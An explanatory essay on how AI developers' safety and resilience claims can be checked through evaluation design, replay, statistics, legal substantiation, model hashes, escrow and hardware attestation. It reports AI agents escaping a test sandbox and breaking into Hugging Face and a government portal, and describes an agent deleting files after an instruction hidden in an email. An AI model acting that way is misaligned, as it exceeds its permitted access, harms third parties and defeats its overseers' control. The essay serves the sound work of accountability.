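# Making AI Safety and Resilience Claims Verifiable through Assurance and Replay

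## What assurance and replay mean

AI companies publish figures about the safety of their models. Suppose one reports that its testers tried 1,000 times to get a new model to help write malicious software, and that the model helped twice. The company designed the test, ran it, scored it and decided which results to publish. It may have done all of this carefully and honestly, but a reader outside the company cannot tell whether it did.

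Assurance means giving someone justified confidence in a safety or resilience claim through evidence, argument and review. Replay provides some of that evidence by rerunning a test or decision, or reconstructing it from records, to check whether the reported result holds. Aviation relies on both. Engineers document an argument that an aircraft is safe, and investigators consult its flight recorder if something goes wrong.

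### What stands behind a published figure

The model in the example is a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The figure would normally appear in a system card, a document in which a company describes a new model's capabilities, testing and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure against harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, a filter that blocks dangerous answers, or an isolated computing environment (a sandbox) for risky tests.

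The test itself is called an evaluation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for engineers, defines the usual terms. Each attempt at a task is a trial, and a grader is the logic that scores it. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tasks and tools and does the scoring. The transcript is the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and tool use in one run. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, using the example of an agent (a model that acts through software tools over many steps) that books flights. The transcript may end with a confirmation, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation, which a checker cannot determine from the transcript alone.

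Harnesses deserve more scrutiny than they usually get. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed to have improved on an older one. The newer model tended to limit how much its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of the improvement disappeared once an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect. This is a software vendor's retelling of one engineer's experience, so it shows only that such things happen. Still, a result like "two in 1,000" always describes a model inside a particular harness, with particular settings and safeguards.

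### Safety claims and resilience claims

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a system will not cause a specified harm under specified conditions. A resilience claim is a statement that a system, company or society can withstand, detect, contain and recover from a failure or attack. For example, a company makes a resilience claim when it says that its monitors will detect any agent that leaves its sandbox and that staff can shut the agent down within ten minutes.

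Safety and resilience claims call for different tests. A resilience claim is about what happens after something goes wrong, so months of operation without a failure are weak evidence for it. Testers have to cause a failure deliberately, or wait for a real one, and time the response.

"Resilience" also has two easily confused meanings. In the shutdown example, it is a property of one system and the company that runs it. Noam (2025), in *Into the next generation of digital protection*, uses the word in a similar sense when he writes about the resiliency of algorithms that are now part of infrastructure and economic systems. OpenAI uses "AI resilience" much more broadly. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, its chief executive and chief scientist, define it in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) as the organisations, systems and people that a society could put in place to anticipate, withstand, adapt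 to and recover from disruption by AI. They compare it to the seatbelts, traffic laws, crash tests and roads that made the car broadly useful. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, turns the idea into an OpenAI Foundation grant programme that funds biological defence, cybersecurity, model safety and research on young people. The broad sense is also used outside OpenAI. The essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* is about the defences outside a model that remain when its safeguards fail.

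Evidence for one sense does little to support the other. A national stockpile of protective equipment is evidence about whether a country could withstand an engineered pandemic, but not about whether a company's sandbox holds. No single party makes the societal claim, so nobody in particular has to answer for it if it turns out to be false. Altman (2026) separates the two senses in *Our principles*, presenting resilience as work for the whole of society and adding that OpenAI must also make its own systems safe.

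They overlap in one respect, though. A crash test checks what a manufacturer sells, and Zaremba calls for independent institutions that evaluate model safety. A society that is resilient in OpenAI's sense would therefore include people who can check OpenAI's claims.

### Exact replay, statistical replay and reconstruction

Exact replay means re-running a model in a way that should reproduce its original output token for token, where a token is the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step. In the running example, a checker picks one of the two attempts in which the model helped. She loads the same snapshot (one fixed version of the model with its settings, instructions and safeguards), gives it the same input with the same random choices, and compares the two texts. A match is good evidence that this snapshot produced this answer, but it is not evidence about the other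 999 attempts. If a company keeps the model's files private, only the company or someone it gives access to can run this check.

Statistical replay is a fresh run of the same test, after which the checker compares the new rate of failure with the reported rate. It is necessary because a model's behaviour normally varies from run to run; as Anthropic warns, a task that an agent passes today it may fail tomorrow. So the checker makes her own 1,000 attempts. Suppose the model helps in four of them. If the true rate is two in 1,000, four or more will come up by luck in about one rerun out of seven, and the company's figure stands. Twenty would be hard to explain that way. An outsider with an ordinary account can sometimes do this, if the company has published the tasks and sells the same snapshot, and if it does not close the account after the first fifty requests for malicious software. (Brundage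 and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith testing, which would help with the last of these.)

Reconstruction means piecing together what happened from stored records, without running the model again. Suppose an agent deletes a firm's folder of invoices. An investigator reads the log, finds the command, and traces it to an instruction hidden in an email the agent had just opened. Running the model again might not help, since the inbox has changed. Reconstruction is the natural method after an accident, but it depends on how complete and accurate the log is.

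Replaying a test does not show that the test was worth running. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes repeatability, where the same starting conditions give the same result, from a broader reproducibility, where a result carries over to other contexts and implementations. Replay mostly concerns repeatability. Anthropic's guide describes an audit of one coding benchmark, which found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the scoring software looked in one particular place. An agent could do everything the task asked and still fail, and a rerun would have reproduced the wrong score.

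### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

Much of the present discussion goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, which grew out of a workshop in April 2019. By then more than 80 AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether anyone followed them. The report, written by people from OpenAI, Google, several universities and a number of research institutes, proposed moving from principles to verifiable claims. It defined these as falsifiable statements whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and arguments. This standard is deliberately looser than mathematical proof, because few interesting claims about AI systems can be proved.

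Brundage and colleagues listed ten mechanisms under the headings of institutions, software and hardware. Third-party auditing gives an outside auditor privileged access to private information, so a developer's claims can be checked without publishing its secrets. An audit trail is a traceable log of the steps in a system's operation, and possibly in its design and testing too; they cited the flight data recorder as a model. Secure hardware isolates a program in a protected part of a processor, now usually called a trusted execution environment. Combined with remote attestation, in which a machine signs a statement about what it is running, this could let a customer confirm that a cloud service is running the model it advertised and not a weaker one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had already broken the assumptions behind some of these protections. The other seven mechanisms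 ranged from rewards for people who find safety flaws to public funding of computing power for academics.

OpenAI, in its own summary of the report, wrote that it would be looking to adopt several of the ten.

### What a checkable claim needs

A claim that outsiders can check depends on a chain: a precise statement, the identity of the system, a record, a re-run, an argument, a review and a consequence. If a company leaves out any of these, readers can't tell from the figure in its system card.

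The statement comes first because everything else depends on it. A checker can't test "Our model is safe", but can test a claim that the model helps in two of every 1,000 attempts, provided the company also specifies what counted as help, who made the attempts and which safeguards were running. If each attempt is independent, an attacker who can try 1,000 times has about an 86% chance of getting help at least once, so the same rate may be reassuring about casual misuse but alarming about a determined attacker. As the 2020 report acknowledged, the drawback of precision is that narrow properties are easier to verify, but people usually care about broad ones.

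If the system's identity is uncertain, a true result may belong to the wrong model. A company can test one snapshot and sell another, or loosen a filter the week after the test, without any intent to deceive. Testers can use hashes to tie a result to exact files. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an accurate finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks as the system changes. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

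A test result also needs transcripts that nobody can alter undetected. Without them, there is no way to rule out that the testers made 5,000 attempts and the company published only the best 1,000, and there is nothing from which to reconstruct an accident. Even a complete record is only one team's account of one run. Without a re-run, nobody can tell whether the measured rate is stable or due to chance, or notice that the result depends on some detail of the original setup.

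Even if the figure survives all of this, it still covers only 1,000 attempts by paid testers, whereas the public wants to know about millions of uses by strangers. Somebody has to argue that the test results apply to public use, for instance by showing that the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as likely attackers. The 2020 report borrowed a scheme for this from safety engineering, called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, in which explicit arguments link each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. When the claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, the finished product is called a safety case. Without an argument, even sound measurements don't justify a conclusion. A common mistake is to assume that a result about one component also holds for the whole system, or for the company that runs it.

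Companies' claims need outside review because people are badly placed to find flaws in their own arguments, and companies have commercial reasons not to look very hard. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains that publication alone cannot replace this review, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Making a claim checkable also accomplishes little by itself, since the claim can go unchecked for years if no customer or regulator asks for a review.

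The last link is a consequence for making a false claim. If a reviewer shows that a claim is false and the company doesn't correct it, delay a release, or lose a sale, the check has changed nothing for the people at risk. Brundage and colleagues anticipated in 2020 that a false claim may go uncorrected when the people harmed have little power, and they concluded that regulation would have to supply some of the pressure.

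Weakness in one step is sometimes tolerable. For example, a reviewer with deep access to a company's records can partly make up for the lack of a full re-run. A vaguely stated claim, or doubt about which system the testers used, is much worse, because every later step then checks something other than the claim.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face; the complaint calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while it ignored or missed signs that agents were getting out (CBS News, *California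 AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says that it has since published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

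## What separates checkable evidence from marketing

Claims such as "our safeguards stop misuse" or "we have strict controls" are hard to test because almost any result is compatible with them. If a tester gets the model to help with a crime, the company can reply that it never claimed to stop every attempt, or that the claim didn't cover that kind of crime or that version of the model.

Of several lists of what a better claim would contain, the shortest is in Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers. It covers what the claim is, what its maker tested, and why the test should count as support for the claim. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026), a self-published method for reading companies' safety documents, has a longer list: the claim's subject, its scope, the threat model (who might cause the harm, and how), the threshold,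 the evidence, and the decision that depends on the result. The decision is easy to forget, but if crossing a threshold doesn't change what the company does, the threshold only describes the model.

These lists are meant for people reading a document. Someone who wants to run the test needs practical details as well.

### Turning a slogan into a claim

A hypothetical company could rewrite the claim "our safeguards stop misuse" by filling in eight fields. In this example, the misuse is ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

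| Field | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| System | The snapshot on sale since 1 September, with its standard filters on |
| Conditions | Ordinary accounts on the public chat service |
| Threshold | Fewer than 1% of attempts succeed |
| Method | Twenty paid security specialists each write five requests for ransomware and word each request in ten ways |
| Number of trials | 1,000, with none left out |
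| Scoring rule | An attempt succeeds if the model's code runs and locks the files on a test machine |
| Access | Outside testers may use the same snapshot and read all 1,000 transcripts in confidence |
| Refuting result | 18 or more successes in a fresh 1,000 attempts |

Suppose 4 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. That failure rate would make poor marketing, but a sceptic would know how to try to disprove it. It doesn't cover fraud, biological weapons, or business customers who reach the model without the filters. To make a claim about misuse in general, the company would have to make a similar claim for each kind of misuse and then argue that the list is long enough.

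How well safeguards appear to work depends heavily on how hard the testers tried to get past them. If the testers ask once and give up, the safeguards will look excellent. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation. Samadi marks a document down if it offers only benchmark scores or a vague mention of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because a reader can't tell from either whether the testers elicited the worst behavior the model is capable of.

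The same transcripts can produce different failure rates under different scoring rules. Suppose that in 11 further attempts the model wrote ransomware with a single bug that a competent programmer would fix in minutes. The rule in the table counts these as refusals, which gives a failure rate of 0.4%. Counting them as failures raises it to 1.5%. The test used 100 requests, each worded ten ways, so if the 4 successes came from 4 different requests, the company could equally report that persistent users succeeded with 4% of requests. All three figures are accurate, but only the first is under the 1% threshold. A company that chooses its scoring rule after reading the transcripts can usually find one that gives a result it likes, so the rule needs to be on record before the test starts.

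### What 4 failures in 1,000 can support

The 4 failures come from a sample, so the company should report the range of true failure rates that fit the result, usually as a 95% interval. Here that interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.0%. If the true rate were 0.11%, only about 2.5% of such tests would produce 4 or more failures. If it were 1.02%, about 2.5% would produce 4 or fewer. The interval includes the rates between these two because none of them would make the result surprising.

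That is nearly a tenfold range. At the low end, someone who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of getting ransomware at least once, and at the high end the chance is over 60%.

Whether the company has shown that fewer than 1% of attempts succeed depends on a statistical convention. The ordinary 95% interval splits the 5% of permitted error between its two ends. Its upper end is 1.02%, so by that convention the company has not shown it. A statistician who cares only about how bad the rate might be can put the whole 5% at the upper end, which lowers the limit to 0.91%, and the company passes. Either convention is defensible if the company commits to it in advance. Both calculations also treat the attempts as independent, but ten wordings of one request are not, so the interval should be somewhat wider than either calculation gives.

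A test with no failures is easy to over-read. Suppose the company makes 300 attempts to get ransomware and none succeeds. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the test still allows a rate near 1%. After *n* attempts with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *n*. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the company needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. The run of 1,000 with 4 failures supports a slightly lower limit than the run of 300 with none, although the second would look much better in an advertisement.

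The figure of 18 in the last row of the table comes from a similar calculation. If the true rate were exactly 1%, a fresh run of 1,000 would produce 18 or more successes only about once in 70 runs, so that result would be good reason to reject the claim. Twelve successes would neither confirm nor refute it. A single rerun would leave many false claims unrefuted, along with many true ones, but a company that names its refuting result in advance at least discloses how far that result is from the claimed rate.

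### How much of what companies publish can be checked

Two audits from 2026 tried to measure how often published claims come with enough detail to be checked. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined whether an outsider could validate each of 61 claims, drawn from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only what the developer had released alongside it. On a six-field rubric for reproducibility, 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had left out part of the test procedure, or outsiders could not access the evaluation setting.

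Chaudhury presents this as a proof of concept, and the sample is small. Even if the 61 claims were drawn at random, the 21% would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Claims from the same document probably share faults, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

Mahule's study, *From Claims to Compliance*, was broader. It examined 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and short descriptions of them, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Mahule rated each claim on a three-point scale aligned with the principles of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation. Overall, 38.1% of claims were well supported, about 42% fell in between, and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety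 claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

Mahule gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims. The interval comes from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing random samples from the same 412 claims and measuring how much the share varies. This accounts for chance in which claims were chosen, but not for the possibility that a stricter reader would have rated the same claims differently, which is the larger worry with any rubric of this kind.

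The 21% and 38.1% figures are compatible because Chaudhury asked whether an outsider could validate a claim, while Mahule asked how well the document supported it. Neither figure measures how many claims are false, since a claim that fails both rubrics may still be accurate. Mahule's sample is also weak evidence about the largest companies in particular, because a great many developers post model cards on Hugging Face. The finding most likely to hold in a better study is that safety claims are less well supported than other claims. To make a safety claim, developers have to draw conclusions about real-world harm from laboratory tests, and more of the details are sensitive.

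A high score on a rubric can be misleading too. Samadi rates documents from 0 to 4 in eight categories but reports confidence in the evidence separately, because a company can write a well-organised document about evidence that no outsider has seen. As a demonstration, Samadi scored a passage from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, in which OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments. The passage lost one of the 4 points for scope because OpenAI partly decides which deployments are major. It got 2 for capability evidence because OpenAI promised to disclose results but did not describe its methods there.

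### OpenAI's perplexity figures

OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). In the paper, Pachocki reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text, a measurement companies usually keep private. He proposes that developers use it to set common limits on how far they go before their safety tools catch up. The paper is a good subject for the eight fields because it is much more precise than most company statements but still hard to check.

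Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Take the natural logarithm of each probability, average them over the whole text and reverse the sign, and the result is the log-perplexity:

log-perplexity = −(1/*t*) × Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | the tokens before it)

Here *t* is the number of tokens and *xᵢ* is the token at position *i*. Lower values are better. OpenAI gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If the logarithm is natural, GPT-3.5 assigned the correct next token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and the 0.76 model about 47%.

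The scoring rule, perplexity, is the best part of the release because its formula is standard and no human grader decides what counts as a good prediction. The scores are clear as long as readers remember that they are for base models, measured after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and before the later stages that turn it into a product. Chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before answering, greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki himself says. According to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that period therefore doesn't appear on the graph.

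The conditions are where an outsider gets stuck. The test text is OpenAI's own source code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot held out of training. Nobody can repeat the measurement without both the code and the models. Sample size is another doubt: thezvi reports that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small, and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, is concerned that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. (thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely.)

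*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, which compared 19 language models, found that perplexity scores are also significantly affected by differences between tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If a model's logarithms for a file add up to 800, a tokenizer that cuts the file into 1,000 tokens gives a score of 0.80, while one that cuts it into 900 gives 0.89, even though the model predicted the whole file equally well. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes a concern that the graph may not correct for this.

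One other company, Microsoft, has used the test. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same held-out code and got 0.819. The figures are comparable because the two companies share a tokenizer. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested measuring bits per byte in future so that companies with different tokenizers could take part. Microsoft's result is useful evidence that another laboratory can run the test, but it doesn't check OpenAI's figures, because Microsoft measured its own model.

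Even if every number is right, Pachocki's proposal to use perplexity as a benchmark for general intelligence is a much larger claim. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that such a benchmark can mislead because perplexity conflates whether a model is correct with how confident it is. Suppose one model gets nine of ten tokens right with 99% confidence but gives the correct answer only a 0.1% chance on the tenth. Another gets eight right with 70% confidence and gives the correct answer a 30% chance on the two it misses. The first has an average log loss (the logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better) of 0.70 and the second 0.53, so the less accurate model looks better.

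Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" once models reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. The forecast is honest, but almost nothing could refute it, because models will surely gain some new ability that somebody considers transformative. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he set no first limit and no date, so the threshold field is empty too. A low score makes a company look good today, but if developers ever agree on a limit, a company would want a high score and could get one by choosing an awkward tokenizer or test text.

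These weaknesses don't make the release mere marketing, because OpenAI gave competitors information they wanted and Pachocki listed most of the weaknesses himself. Outsiders can learn a lot from the figures but have to take them on trust for now.

### The law on unsupported claims

Under US law, advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they publish it, even if the claim later turns out to be true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, set out this rule in its 1984 policy statement on advertising substantiation, which requires a reasonable basis for objective claims. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on how much damage a false claim would do. An advertiser that says "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim.

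The FTC applied this to AI in its 2025 case against Workado, which advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing put the tool's accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, and that the developer had fitted the underlying model to academic writing. In the table's terms, Workado gave a number without the conditions. Workado settled and agreed not to make such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

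Investors have separate protection. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, settled with the investment adviser Delphia in one of its first cases about "AI washing", or exaggerating one's use of AI. Delphia had told the public that it fed its clients' data into machine-learning models to choose investments. The SEC found that Delphia had never built this capability. Delphia paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC had to establish whether the AI existed, which is far easier than establishing whether a model's safeguards work.

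These cases give companies a reason to keep their claims vague. An objective claim such as "98% accurate" gets a company into trouble, while "industry-leading safety" may count as puffery, the legal term for a boast too vague for anyone to rely on, which needs no evidence. A developer that fills in all eight fields therefore gives regulators something to prosecute, and a rival that uses only adjectives may be safer. That protection is incomplete because the FTC also looks at what an advertisement implies, but it still discourages checkable claims.

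State attorneys general have started testing how far consumer law applies to AI companies. On 1 June, Florida's attorney general announced a suit alleging that OpenAI concealed serious risks of ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, eight more states sued in their own courts, alleging that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).

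California's suit of 16 November concerns OpenAI's internal testing, which customers never see. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* contrasts the alleged assurance of strict control and constant oversight with OpenAI's account that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when the victim told it, days later.

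In that assurance, "constant oversight" is easier to check than "strict", which has no threshold. A single unwatched stretch would refute constant oversight, so the state has a serious argument if the attack ran for two and a half days before OpenAI noticed. Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, which the complaint paraphrases in its opening pages. The system field also matters. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes the safeguards used in its released models when it trains and experiments. If so, good results for ChatGPT are not evidence about the models that escaped.

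California and OpenAI also disagree about how serious the incidents were. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. IBTimes UK notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesman as saying the company has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack, while the state points to an agent that got into an Australian government health statistics portal in June. The spokesman also denied that the company had stonewalled investigators and said it had briefed them several times. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that Bonta's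 office maintains OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

A lawsuit can produce evidence as well as penalties. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, when each side must hand over relevant records, might yield a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this works only if the parties don't settle before trial. Regulators could also look for evidence, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that privacy and consumer agencies probably lack the AI expertise to investigate a complaint that a training data disclosure is misleading. It recommends that lawmakers not require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create a way to verify them.

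Companies may also keep useful numbers private because they fear liability. After OpenAI published its perplexity scores, the commentator thezvi urged Anthropic to do the same, then conceded that it might be unable to. Anthropic had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period, when companies limit what they say, until 14 December. Investors might also sue over the number's absence from its prospectus. This account of Anthropic's position is thezvi's guess.

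### Honest claims that outsiders cannot check

The invented company might have done everything right and still be unable to publish its proof. Its 4 successful transcripts contain working ransomware and the wording that produced it, and anyone could copy both before the company fixed the weakness. The other 996 are less dangerous, but published requests will probably end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then refuse those exact sentences and little else. OpenAI has the same problem with its source code, because a test is no longer held out once it is on the internet.

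Secrecy is also legitimate when records contain users' private conversations, or when disclosure would give away the model itself. But a company with something to hide can give the same reasons. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) observe in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers in a race may be tempted to overstate how well their systems perform, and that limited outside access makes this easier. They also observe that companies commonly justify these limits by citing trade secrets, privacy and security.

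One way to judge whether a company should withhold a field is to ask what an attacker or competitor would gain from it. The successful requests would help an attacker. The number of attempts, the scoring rule, the snapshot date and the total of 4 failures would be of almost no use, so a company has no good security reason to withhold them. A breakdown of failures by technique is in between, because it would show attackers where to start. Samadi's scoring is similar in that a redaction can earn partial credit if the company explains what it withheld and why, while evidence that a document never mentions earns little or nothing, even if it exists.

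Some honest claims would remain impractical to check even if the company published everything. Suppose it says that its agents escape their sandbox less than once in a million runs. By the rule of three (3/*n*), testers would need about three million runs without an escape to support this at the 95% confidence level, and every run would have to resemble real use. The company may be right and may have sound engineering reasons for its claim, but it would be offering an argument about its design, supported only in part by test results.

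## Showing which system was tested and what it did

The ransomware claim in the previous section was about "the snapshot on sale since 1 September, with its standard filters on". That is more precise than a product name, but a customer in October still can't tell whether she is using the same system the testers used. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, made this complaint in a talk on 29 August (transcript on archive.tw, 2026). Tang said that an unnamed company's "model 4.5" may be a weaker model tomorrow under the same number, whereas people who download a macOS update can compare hashes to confirm that they all have the same package.

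### Why a model name is not enough

A company can change how an AI system behaves without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training. The blog post *The Prompt Is the Meaning* lists what a production system acts on besides the user's sentence, including the developer's instructions, retrieved documents, tool definitions, memory and configuration. A snapshot has to list these, along with some parts that users never see.

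| Part | What the snapshot should list | A change that the name would hide |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A hash of every weight file | Extra training to make the model refuse less |
| Number format | How many bits store each weight | Rounding 16-bit numbers to 8 bits to save memory |
| System prompt | The exact text of the standing instructions | A new line about trusting programmers |
| Settings | Randomness, length limits, reasoning budget | A smaller reasoning budget at busy times |
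| Safeguards | Each filter's version and threshold | A looser threshold after complaints about false alarms |
| Tools and memory | Tool versions, permissions, readable data | Access to the open web |
| Routing | The rules that decide which model answers | A smaller model for requests that look easy |
| Serving software | Program versions and processor type | An update that changes how the server groups requests |

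The number format of a model's weights is easy to overlook. Storing each weight in fewer bits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run and often hardly affects it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several open models with their 8-bit versions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 35.6% on a set of mathematics problems in both formats, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 20.4% to 15.2% in the 8-bit format. These tests measured ability, so they don't show how quantization affects a model's refusals.

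Publishing source code doesn't establish which system is running either. The social network X has published code for its "For You" feed. According to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the release appears to leave out the weightings that decide which posts rank highest, and the live feed probably uses a different model from the published one. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reports that Elon Musk promised in July to open the whole codebase and, more usefully, to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matches it.

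### Hashes, reproducible builds and lists of parts

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A company can publish the hash of its model's weights without revealing the weights, because nobody can work backwards from the hash to recover them.

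If two hashes match, the files are identical. A mismatch doesn't show how much changed, because moving one comma in the system prompt changes the hash as completely as swapping the model. It is therefore better for a company to hash each row of the table separately, then hash the list of those hashes. Customers would see one short identifier, and an assessor with access to the list could find the row that changed.

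Software suppliers already keep similar lists. A software bill of materials names a program's components, with their versions and suppliers, so that a customer can check whether the program contains a library with a newly discovered flaw. When the US Department of Commerce published minimum elements for these lists in 2021, it recommended including component hashes but did not require them.

A bill of materials is only the supplier's statement. Reproducible builds let outsiders check part of it by compiling the published source code under specified conditions and comparing the result with the distributed program. If the two match bit for bit, the program was built from that source. Volunteers on Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, have worked on this for more than a decade. An AI company could do the same for its serving software and test harness, but not for its weights, because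 the equivalent of compiling is training the model again. Retraining a frontier model is very expensive and would almost certainly produce different weights.

Hosted models pose a more basic problem because customers cannot hash files that are on the company's servers. If the company publishes a hash, it commits to a claim about what it runs, but nobody outside the company can yet check whether its servers are running those files.

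### Publishing a hash, recording the test and escrowing the model

A 2026 proposal is meant to close this gap in three steps. First, a company would include a hash of each deployed snapshot in the model's ID. If the company ran the model deterministically, so that the same input always gave the same output, others could test by replay whether the model matched its ID. Second, the company would run its system-card tests inside a trusted execution environment, which would record the complete transcripts and sign a statement of what ran. Third, it would put a copy of the system with the same hash into escrow, to be released on a schedule it had committed to beforehand.

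Under the proposal, the escrowed model could be released, for example, once public models surpass it on every tracked risk. Releasing it should then add little danger, and anyone could check its hash and rerun the tests. Until then, the company could use zero-knowledge proofs, which establish a fact without revealing anything else, to show that the committed model produced a particular output.

Escrow is the most original part and the hardest to carry out. Its main benefit is deterrence, because a company that misreports a test today would know that outsiders will eventually rerun it. But people who relied on a false claim would learn the truth after the damage, possibly years later. Somebody also has to decide when public models have caught up, using the same kinds of evaluation whose reliability is in doubt. And a model may still contain trade secrets or memorised personal data long after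 it has stopped being dangerous.

Criminals and governments would also want to steal the copy held in escrow. To keep a single break-in from exposing it, the company could encrypt the copy and divide the key among five institutions, any three of which could open it together. The deposit would need to include the harness, settings and serving software as well as the weights. Ideally it would also include some of the original hardware, since a rerun on different processors may not match.

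### How hardware attestation works

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, worked out the recorded test in detail. They assumed that a developer won't hand over its model, that an assessor won't hand over its questions (the developer could train on them), and that neither trusts the owner of the computer. Engineers call a running trusted execution environment an enclave. The protocol goes roughly like this:

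1. The enclave starts from a software image that everyone can inspect, and the hardware hashes the image and firmware as they load.
2. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone may use the public key to lock data, but the private key that unlocks it never leaves the enclave.
3. The hardware signs a statement containing the hashes and the public key, using a secret that nobody is supposed to be able to extract from the chip.
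4. The developer and the assessor check the signature against the manufacturer's public key, and compare the hashes with those of the image they inspected.
5. The developer sends its model and the assessor sends its test code and questions, all encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
6. The enclave hashes what it has received and runs the test.
7. The hardware signs a second statement, which ties the score to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.

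The company can later serve customers from another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model. Project VAIL's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* calls this property "verifiability", a much narrower meaning than in the 2020 report on verifiable claims.

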